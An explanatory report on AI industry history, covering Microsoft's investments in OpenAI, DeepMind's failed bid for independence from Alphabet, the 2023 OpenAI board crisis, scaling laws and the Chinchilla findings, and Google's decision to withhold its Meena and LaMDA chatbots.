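In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Microsoft's executives discussed the criticism the following month, and Nadella thought they should take it seriously. Altman was eager to please Microsoft, and wrote during negotiations in February 2021 that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". That March the companies agreed that Microsoft would invest up to $2 billion more, but they did not disclose the deal for almost two years.

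| Date | Money | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft, with an option on another | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider and preferred commercial partner; its rights stop at AGI |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion from Microsoft | Undisclosed until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion from Microsoft | The partnership expands; AGI remains outside Microsoft's rights |
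| October 2025 | OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft holds about 27%; its rights to models last until 2032, even after AGI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft get an upper limit | Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud |

By 2022 Microsoft's money came with expectations about revenue. Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's partnerships and applied work, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure before investing again, possibly as much as $10 billion. OpenAI responded by hiring more salespeople and expanding its business with large companies. This is the clearest evidence that Microsoft's money affected OpenAI's priorities before ChatGPT. Karpathy had warned that investors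 might push OpenAI in the wrong direction, and Microsoft could do so without a board seat or a veto because OpenAI would soon need more money.

Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own researchers had to do without, GeekWire reported. In April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up the stronger company. To avoid this, Nadella wanted access to everything OpenAI invented and enough expertise inside Microsoft to use it.

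The $10 billion followed in January 2023. A memo to Microsoft's board that month projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella confirmed the figure in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero. Wetter estimated that Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, would pass $100 billion by the middle of 2026.

### Project Mario

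DeepMind had less to bargain with because it had already sold itself. By late 2012 Peter Thiel, one of its first backers, had stopped investing, and Hassabis disliked raising money. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute. The ethics board meant to protect DeepMind's mission had failed, and Musk and Hoffman, who attended its only meeting, went on to back OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed.

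DeepMind's founders then sought a different kind of protection, in an effort called Project Mario. In March 2026, the magazine Colossus published an excerpt from Mallaby's book that describes the effort. The founders proposed that a new board of nine oversee DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither company could have won a vote without persuading at least two of the independents. This would have been a remarkable concession by Alphabet, which owned DeepMind and paid all its bills.

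The plan got as far as a term sheet, a written outline of a deal, in 2016. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. The LessWrong reviewer describes significant tension between him and Hassabis around 2017. The reviewer thinks Google's founders understood better than Pichai how important AI might become but were no longer active enough in the company to overrule his focus on the near term. Pichai had reason to object even if he shared their view of AI, because Google increasingly relied on machine learning and the proposal would have given outsiders the deciding votes over one of its two AI laboratories.

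DeepMind's leaders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside to pay for their independence. Hoffman pledged $1 billion, as much as Microsoft later put into OpenAI in its first deal. But at DeepMind's 2018 rate of spending, $5 billion would have lasted less than seven years, and its costs were rising quickly. DeepMind would also have had to find another source of compute, or rent it from the parent company it was trying to leave.

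The talks ended in 2021 with DeepMind still wholly owned by Alphabet. DeepMind's founders could ask for autonomy or threaten to leave, but they could not take the company with them. OpenAI kept much more independence from Microsoft because it had never sold itself and because Microsoft's executives believed it had another possible customer for its research. Google had no comparable reason to worry that DeepMind would go to Amazon.

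### The OpenAI board crisis

On paper, OpenAI had more independence from its main investor, Microsoft, than Project Mario was meant to give DeepMind from Google. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but had to reinstate him five days later.

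Four directors decided to remove Altman: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On the night of Thursday 16 November, they told Murati, by then chief technology officer, and asked her to take over. The next day, she warned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. The directors' public statement gave only one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, left that evening with several colleagues.

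Microsoft set up a new subsidiary over the weekend to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella announced the offer on Sunday night, after the board had appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Nadella later confirmed that hiring the whole team would have cost about $25 billion, much of it to replace the OpenAI shares employees stood to lose. The directors still had the legal power to run OpenAI, but they risked losing almost all its staff.

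Nadella did not want to use the subsidiary. He testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to join Microsoft's competitors. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News. Offering the subsidiary was still the most useful thing Microsoft did, because it made the employees' threat to leave believable. They could leave together, keep working on the same kind of models and give up little money. The veto over "Major Decisions" did not apply, because dismissing a chief executive was not one of them.

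Microsoft also had some influence over who replaced the directors. While negotiating his return on 21 November, Altman asked Nadella and Scott what they thought of possible candidates. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, but Summers joined. Nadella stressed in court that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Microsoft seems to have been an influential adviser. The employees had the most power that week because they could destroy OpenAI's value by leaving, and Microsoft strengthened their position.

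The people involved still disagree about why the board acted. Toner and McCauley testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that OpenAI could make a major release without telling the board. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a preview built on existing technology, but he conceded that he had probably not emailed them about the release. Toner has since accused him of giving the board inaccurate information several times, and of trying to remove her after she co-wrote a paper he considered critical of OpenAI. According to People Matters, Sutskever gave evidence in 2026 about his concerns about Altman's leadership. In an earlier deposition, he had described a long memo to the other directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one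 another.

Nadella testified that there might have been "some jealousy coming through" from the directors, according to Windows Central. His view deserves less weight than the testimony of the people who voted, because he was not present at their discussions and had a large stake in Altman's success. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded the directors acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The review also had a weakness, since the board that commissioned it had taken office on the condition that Altman return.

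Even so, in most of these accounts the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. The accounts do not support the popular story that the board was trying to stop a dangerous new model. The crisis therefore did not directly test whether OpenAI's board could choose safety over profit. But a board that could not dismiss a chief executive it distrusted would probably have found it just as hard to stop a profitable release that staff and investors wanted.

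### Anthropic's two backers

Anthropic depended on two large companies instead of one. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, a commitment it doubled in November 2024, and Google agreed in October 2023 to invest up to $2 billion. Google already owned DeepMind, so it was funding a competitor to its own laboratory. It had a good commercial reason to do so, since Anthropic would rent Google's cloud and chips whichever laboratory had the better model.

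Neither company got much formal power. According to court filings that The New York Times obtained in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seat. Anthropic could also sell its models through both companies' clouds, so it could have turned to one backer if the other had made unreasonable demands. OpenAI could not easily do this because it had an exclusive agreement.

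The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its powers to demand internal documents about these partnerships. Its *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the two Anthropic deals, which together involved more than $20 billion. The investors received shares, part of the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation rights, control rights and exclusivity. FTC staff warned that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing and engineers. In a public summary, they also noted that all three investors develop their own AI models, so each was financing a competitor.

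The report did not find that anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson published a partial dissent, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), days before he became the FTC's chairman. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance was still uncertain in August 2025.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers and did not open an in-depth investigation into any of them. It decided in 2024 that Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell below the size at which it could intervene, and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not since gained control of the company. British merger law applies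 only when the level of control changes, so the regulator had no case to pursue, but it did not find that Microsoft's influence was harmless.

### How both bargains changed

The AGI exception became a serious problem once people at both companies thought OpenAI might invoke it. Under the old terms, Microsoft would lose its rights to later models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. By then the companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit, according to Willison's (2026) history of the clause. Profit is an unusual way to define intelligence, but a court could apply this test more easily than one about mastering human knowledge.

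In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft each had something the other wanted. OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing this change by the end of the year. But the change was one of the "Major Decisions" that needed Microsoft's consent, so the veto Microsoft had held since 2019, which had been useless during the board crisis, now gave it considerable leverage.

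Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October, it received about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. The agreement also removed the limits on Microsoft's returns and extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those to models developed after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI on its own, which would reduce its dependence on OpenAI.

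The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder. It kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so it still has final legal authority. But it lost the power to deny its largest investor access to AGI by declaring that AGI existed. On paper, that power was the mission's strongest contractual protection, though nobody knows whether the board would have dared to use it against the company that supplied OpenAI's computers.

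The rest of the exception lasted six more months. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would buy capacity on Amazon's AI chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In April, Microsoft (2026) published new terms that let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Microsoft kept its stake, but Horvitz's 2018 fear that OpenAI would take its work to Amazon had largely come true.

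DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes him as wanting time to "focus on the big picture" now that AGI felt close. Google did not replace him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, took over the daily work as a senior vice-president. He reports to Pichai, who had objected to DeepMind's independence a decade earlier.

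*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said Google was absorbing the laboratory and moving power from London to California. One of them called the change a small step in a longer trend. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, with Hassabis and much of the leadership staying in London. The engineers spoke anonymously during a shake-up, so they may have exaggerated. But the new reporting line does give Pichai more direct authority than he had before.

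DeepMind's staff had already tested their influence that spring. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, and a group in London began trying to form a union. Google kept the contract and declined to recognise the union voluntarily, but offered talks. OpenAI's employees had got their way in 2023 because almost all of them threatened to leave at once and Microsoft was ready to hire them. DeepMind's researchers were also in demand, but Google could withstand their departures because they left individually for different competitors.

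Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day Hassabis stepped aside and founded a company called Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues. Google will invest in the company and provide its cloud computing, much as Microsoft did for OpenAI in 2019.

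## Did OpenAI overtake Google in language models, and if so how?

OpenAI overtook Google twice. GPT-3, described in May 2020, was the most capable language model anyone had published until DeepMind described Gopher in December 2021. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, which took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3. OpenAI went ahead again when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The title of Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* sums up the popular view of these events. That view is fair as far as products go, but Google's published models were probably better than OpenAI's throughout 2022.

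### How a transformer works

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Older neural language models read one token at a time and kept a running summary of what they had read. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once.

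A transformer turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers. In a step called attention, it updates each word's list with information from the other words, giving more weight to those it scores as more relevant. In "The dog chased the balloon until it burst", after enough training, "balloon" should count for more than "dog" when the model updates the list for "it". GPT-3 repeats this step in 96 layers before it predicts the next word.

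Graphics processors are good at doing many calculations at once, so a transformer can use large numbers of them efficiently. Sutskever had wanted this in 2017, when he told Musk that progress depended on running very big experiments quickly.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI and Google each trained a transformer on large amounts of ordinary text in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-1 had about 100 million parameters and learned to predict the next token using only the words before it. Google's BERT had about three times as many parameters and learned to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. In the sentence about the dog, BERT could use "burst" to work out what "it" meant, while GPT-1 had to interpret "it" before reaching "burst". BERT scored better than GPT-1 on the standard tests of the time and was useful to a search engine, but its training did not suit it to writing.

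Both models needed *fine-tuning*, which is extra training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. OpenAI continued with next-token prediction and made the network larger. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs. It could also attempt tasks it had not been fine-tuned for, though it usually did them badly. It answered 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

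By early 2020 GPT-2 was no longer the largest language model. Google had trained T5, with 11 billion parameters, and Microsoft had trained Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. But OpenAI had a method for estimating how much better a much larger model would perform. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how a model's loss changes with its size, training data and compute. The loss measures prediction error, and it falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

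A scaling law is a formula fitted to these measurements. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 in response to GPT-3, used this one:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. At that loss, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 18%. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and a thousand times as much as GPT-3 used would lower it to about 1.24, or a probability of 29%.

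Small reductions in loss like these can reflect important abilities. Gwern gives the example of a model that cannot match "he" or "she" to the right person in a sentence. Any reader would notice the mistake at once, but fixing it improves the model's predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character because such pronouns make up so little of a text. By this argument, the last small gains require something like reasoning.

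OpenAI could use the law to estimate roughly how well a model 100 times larger would predict text before spending the money to train it, but not to predict what the model would be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly improved. For example, the versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full-size model got about 80%. Some of these jumps may come from the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides gradual progress. But the paper also reports jumps on multiple-choice tests, where this explanation works less well.

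Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3 as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It learned from 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The main result was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, without fine-tuning. On the Natural Questions benchmark, it answered 14.6% of questions correctly with no examples and 29.9% with 64. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it got 71.2% with examples, which matched or beat models fine-tuned for the test under the same conditions.

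GPT-3 was poor at some tasks that smaller models did well. It scored 46.8% on a reading test based on high-school exams, while a fine-tuned descendant of BERT with only 223 million parameters had passed 90%. OpenAI's lead in 2020 was therefore in generality, since GPT-3 could do many tasks passably without users having to collect thousands of examples for each.

Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 at first. Gwern recalled two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), that "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" had been the consensus. Opinion changed in the months after the model's release as people tried it themselves, and the GPT-3 paper won an award at a leading conference.

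### Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM

DeepMind's reply came 19 months later. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher beat the best published language model result on 100 of the 124 tasks compared. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 60.0%, against 43.9% for GPT-3 and 25% for random guessing. It improved much less in mathematics, logic and common sense, and did worse than earlier models on several tasks.

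Researchers estimate the compute behind such models with a simple rule:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how each one should change. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Model | Published | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Tokens per parameter |
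|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 |

The rule is accurate enough for these comparisons. Gwern's figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 converts to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind counted 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, about 14% above the estimate in the table. It treated Gopher and Chinchilla as having used the same compute.

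Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on almost every benchmark. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) had first trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. OpenAI's scaling-law paper had recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size, so that a laboratory with ten times the compute would make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. DeepMind's team found that size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase in compute.

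They traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. A model does best if this rate falls to a low level just as training ends. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, so any loss they measured partway through was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. This distorted the comparison between size and data. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

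DeepMind summarised its results in a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the network's limited size and by the limited amount of training text. With the constants the team fitted, limited size added about 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited data added about 0.25, while the figures for Chinchilla were 0.08 and 0.16. DeepMind had used Gopher's compute to reduce the size term, which was already small.

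The constants are open to dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and challenged DeepMind's reported confidence intervals. The main finding is better supported, because DeepMind reached it by three methods and then tested it by training Chinchilla. Researchers have since reduced it to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model with more training, because it is cheaper to run.

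Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, beating Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and doing worse in four. It averaged 65.1% on 62 other varied tasks, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted on average that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% in June 2023, so Chinchilla passed their forecast more than a year early.

Some of DeepMind's comparisons need care. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, and that text may have included more of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of pure text prediction. They also noted that GPT-3 was tested on the school reading exams with a different question format, so the large gap reported in the Gopher paper is not a like-for-like comparison. Both papers compared DeepMind's models with the 2020 version of GPT-3, although OpenAI had improved its models since then.

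PaLM followed within days of Chinchilla. It was the first GPT-style model to beat chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla had both failed to do so. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had suspected that the GPT design was at fault and proposed a model that reads text in both directions, as BERT does. According to Wei and colleagues, Google succeeded by making a GPT-style model bigger.

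By DeepMind's new estimates, PaLM was also far too large for the amount of text it learned from. The compute used to train it would have suited a model of roughly 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Google's engineers had presumably begun training before DeepMind published its results, but it is striking that they made such a large mistake while another part of Alphabet was showing how to avoid it.

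### GPT-4 and the lead by year

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no parameter count, training data or compute, citing competition as well as safety, so the table's calculation cannot include GPT-4. The report did give an MMLU score of 86.4%, nearly 19 points above Chinchilla's. OpenAI also reported accurately predicting some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, so it was still relying on scaling laws to plan its largest runs.

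| Year | Capability lead | Deployment lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google, with BERT | Google, inside its own products |
| 2019 | Split: OpenAI in writing, Google in tests of understanding | Google, inside its own products |
| 2020 | OpenAI from May | Google by number of users; OpenAI for direct access to a general model |
| 2021 | OpenAI until Gopher in December, judging by published models | As in 2020 |
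| 2022 | DeepMind and Google in the spring; probably OpenAI from August, in private | OpenAI from November |
| 2023, to March | OpenAI, with GPT-4 | OpenAI |

Which company leads in the deployment column depends on what counts as using a language model. Far more people used Google's models than OpenAI's in 2020 and 2021, but most of them were searching the web and did not know a language model was involved. From mid-2020, OpenAI let outside developers send GPT-3 any text they liked, while Google offered the public nothing comparable. If only general-purpose models that people could use directly count, OpenAI led from then on.

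Because of secrecy, the dates in the capability column may be later than the dates when the labs reached each capability. The Gopher paper dates its training dataset to November 2020, so DeepMind was working on a large language model within six months of GPT-3 and a year before it announced one. It may have matched OpenAI well before December 2021. OpenAI, in turn, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next months testing it before announcing it, so Google's clear lead in the spring of 2022 may have lasted only about four months.

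### Why OpenAI got there first

Google could have afforded to build GPT-3. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post written soon after the model appeared, estimated that it cost $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. That was less than 0.1% of the roughly $20 billion Google was spending on research and development each year. Karpathy was right that OpenAI needed a rich backer, and Microsoft supplied the supercomputer, but a lack of money cannot explain why Google did not train such a model first.

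In 2020, Gwern attributed OpenAI's lead to its belief in scale, which its rivals did not share. Gwern described Google Brain as "entirely too practical and short-term focused" to spend heavily on a speculative model. DeepMind, in this account, thought that large networks mattered but that researchers still had to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, somewhat as evolution had assembled the brain. OpenAI could not compete that way with a fraction of DeepMind's staff, so it had little to lose by betting that simple methods would keep improving with size.

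Other evidence supports his account of what people believed. In January 2020, Kahn placed OpenAI firmly among those who thought size mattered most and found that few outside researchers agreed. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked whether OpenAI's people had heard of the law of diminishing returns. The question was reasonable, since even Gwern had expected returns to be diminishing by the time models reached 100 billion parameters.

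OpenAI was betting on large training runs in general, rather than on language alone as is popularly thought. Besides its language work, in 2019 it announced a team of programs that beat the world champions at Dota 2 and a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. These projects all relied on large-scale training, and the Dota programs had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game. OpenAI put more of its effort into language once that was where large runs were succeeding.

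Gwern was wrong about how long OpenAI's advantage would last. He thought its competitors were too set in their ways to admit their mistake before it was too late, and in October 2020 he pointed out that nobody had yet built a model close to GPT-3's size. DeepMind finished assembling Gopher's dataset the next month. By May 2022 he described DeepMind and Google Brain as laboratories that prioritised scaling.

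The belief in scale was easy to copy once GPT-3 had shown it was correct. Gwern quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that one could be built. OpenAI published the equivalent secret, that scaling worked, along with GPT-3's size, design and results. Google then took OpenAI's idea and ran it on more machines, roughly as Karpathy had feared in 2018. DeepMind even copied the mistake in OpenAI's scaling law when it trained Gopher, then corrected it with Chinchilla. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, took the belief in scale to Anthropic.

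DeepMind was late partly because it preferred reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The method had produced its most famous successes, from Atari to AlphaGo. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence", while Sutskever liked OpenAI because it revered engineers. But OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning, for Dota and the robotic hand. The bigger difference was that DeepMind tended to credit its successes to the algorithm, while OpenAI tended to credit the size of the experiment.

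DeepMind's doubts about scale also had some basis. Rae and colleagues found that Gopher was no better than much smaller models at certain kinds of mathematics, and thought scale alone was unlikely to produce a breakthrough in these areas. Google researchers soon found that models did much better on mathematical word problems when they wrote out their intermediate steps. This helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more, so the improvement required both a new technique and a large model.

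The effect of the division between Google Brain and DeepMind is harder to assess, because neither published how much compute it had. The division did not stop Google from training PaLM, by far the largest model in the table, but it probably did lead to waste. Alphabet paid for two separate series of large models, and PaLM's designers did not benefit from what DeepMind was learning about data. DeepMind was also still spreading its effort in 2022, when it published Gato, a single model that could play games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. Gwern says this line of work ended when Pichai ordered the merger and told DeepMind to concentrate on Gemini. By then, Google's management evidently thought it had been running too many projects.

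Training on human feedback contributed more to OpenAI's products than to its lead in raw capability. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a question might get an answer or more questions. In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version trained to do what users asked. People first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the second network scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

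Google had no technical reason to be behind in training models to follow instructions. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had developed the basic method together in 2017, and Google had trained its own instruction-following models by 2021. But OpenAI already had paying customers, and it learned from their requests what people wanted from a language model. ChatGPT combined a somewhat better InstructGPT with a convenient web page, and Gwern later wrote that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular this would be.

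## Why did Google hold back its chatbots, and what changed after ChatGPT?

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the engineers who built it wanted the public to use it. Executives turned them down several times. They said the chatbot might offend or mislead people, but they were also protecting Google's reputation and its search business. Google opened a chatbot to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, although its researchers still could not stop such programs from inventing facts.

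### Meena and LaMDA

Google's best early chatbot, Meena, began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. Google announced it in January 2020 in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020). Meena was a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters, somewhat larger than GPT-2, and Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

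Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, had people chat with Meena about anything they liked. Raters then marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The chatbot's score was the average of the two percentages:

score = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

The second question is meant to catch evasive programs. The researchers wrote a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible and none of them specific, so it scored 35%. People scored 86% in open conversation, because 97% of what they wrote made sense but only 75% of it was specific. Meena scored 79%, and Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several competitions, scored 56%. In one conversation, Meena wrote that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences" and that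 horses go to "Hayvard". The researchers could not find this joke in the training data.

They also compared versions of Meena and found that the score rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, the measure of prediction error in OpenAI's scaling laws. Meena's perplexity of 10.2 means that its predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely tokens. So in the same month that OpenAI published its scaling laws, Google Brain had evidence that better prediction produced better conversation.

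Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. Pichai presented it at Google's annual conference in May 2021 with two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. He warned that LaMDA was early research and could give "nonsensical responses", VentureBeat reported.

The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. It took at least as much compute to train as GPT-3, judging by the hardware and training time that *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes. To answer a user, the model first wrote several possible replies, and a classifier discarded those it scored as unsafe. The model could then check factual claims with a search engine, a calculator and a translator, and revise its text to match what it found. Finally, it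 ranked the remaining replies by how sensible, specific and interesting they were. It learned to do this from thousands of sample conversations that people had rated.

Making Google's LaMDA model larger improved its conversation but did much less for its safety or accuracy. Training it on people's ratings improved all three, but it remained far behind the crowdworkers (people paid by the task) Google compared it with at avoiding unsafe replies and making claims that reliable sources supported. When the researchers had LaMDA teach facts about Mount Everest while pretending to be the mountain, about 30% of its responses contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source. When it recommended music, 7% of its replies had a broken link.

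These are poor results for a company whose main product answers questions. But Google's unreleased chatbot could look up information, which ChatGPT could not do when OpenAI released it ten months later, so in this respect Google's chatbot was more carefully designed.

### Why executives refused

Google gave its first public reason for holding back a chatbot before it faced any competition. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that the company was not releasing a demonstration of its chatbot Meena because of the challenges of "tackling safety and bias", though it might share the model with researchers in the coming months. Clark (2020), who then worked on policy at OpenAI, called this a "different release strategy" in his newsletter. MIT Technology Review said Google was probably right to vet the model first. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had produced racist and misogynistic abuse within hours of its release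 on Twitter in 2016.

A March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, reports that Meena's developers asked for a limited release like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, add it to Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public version.

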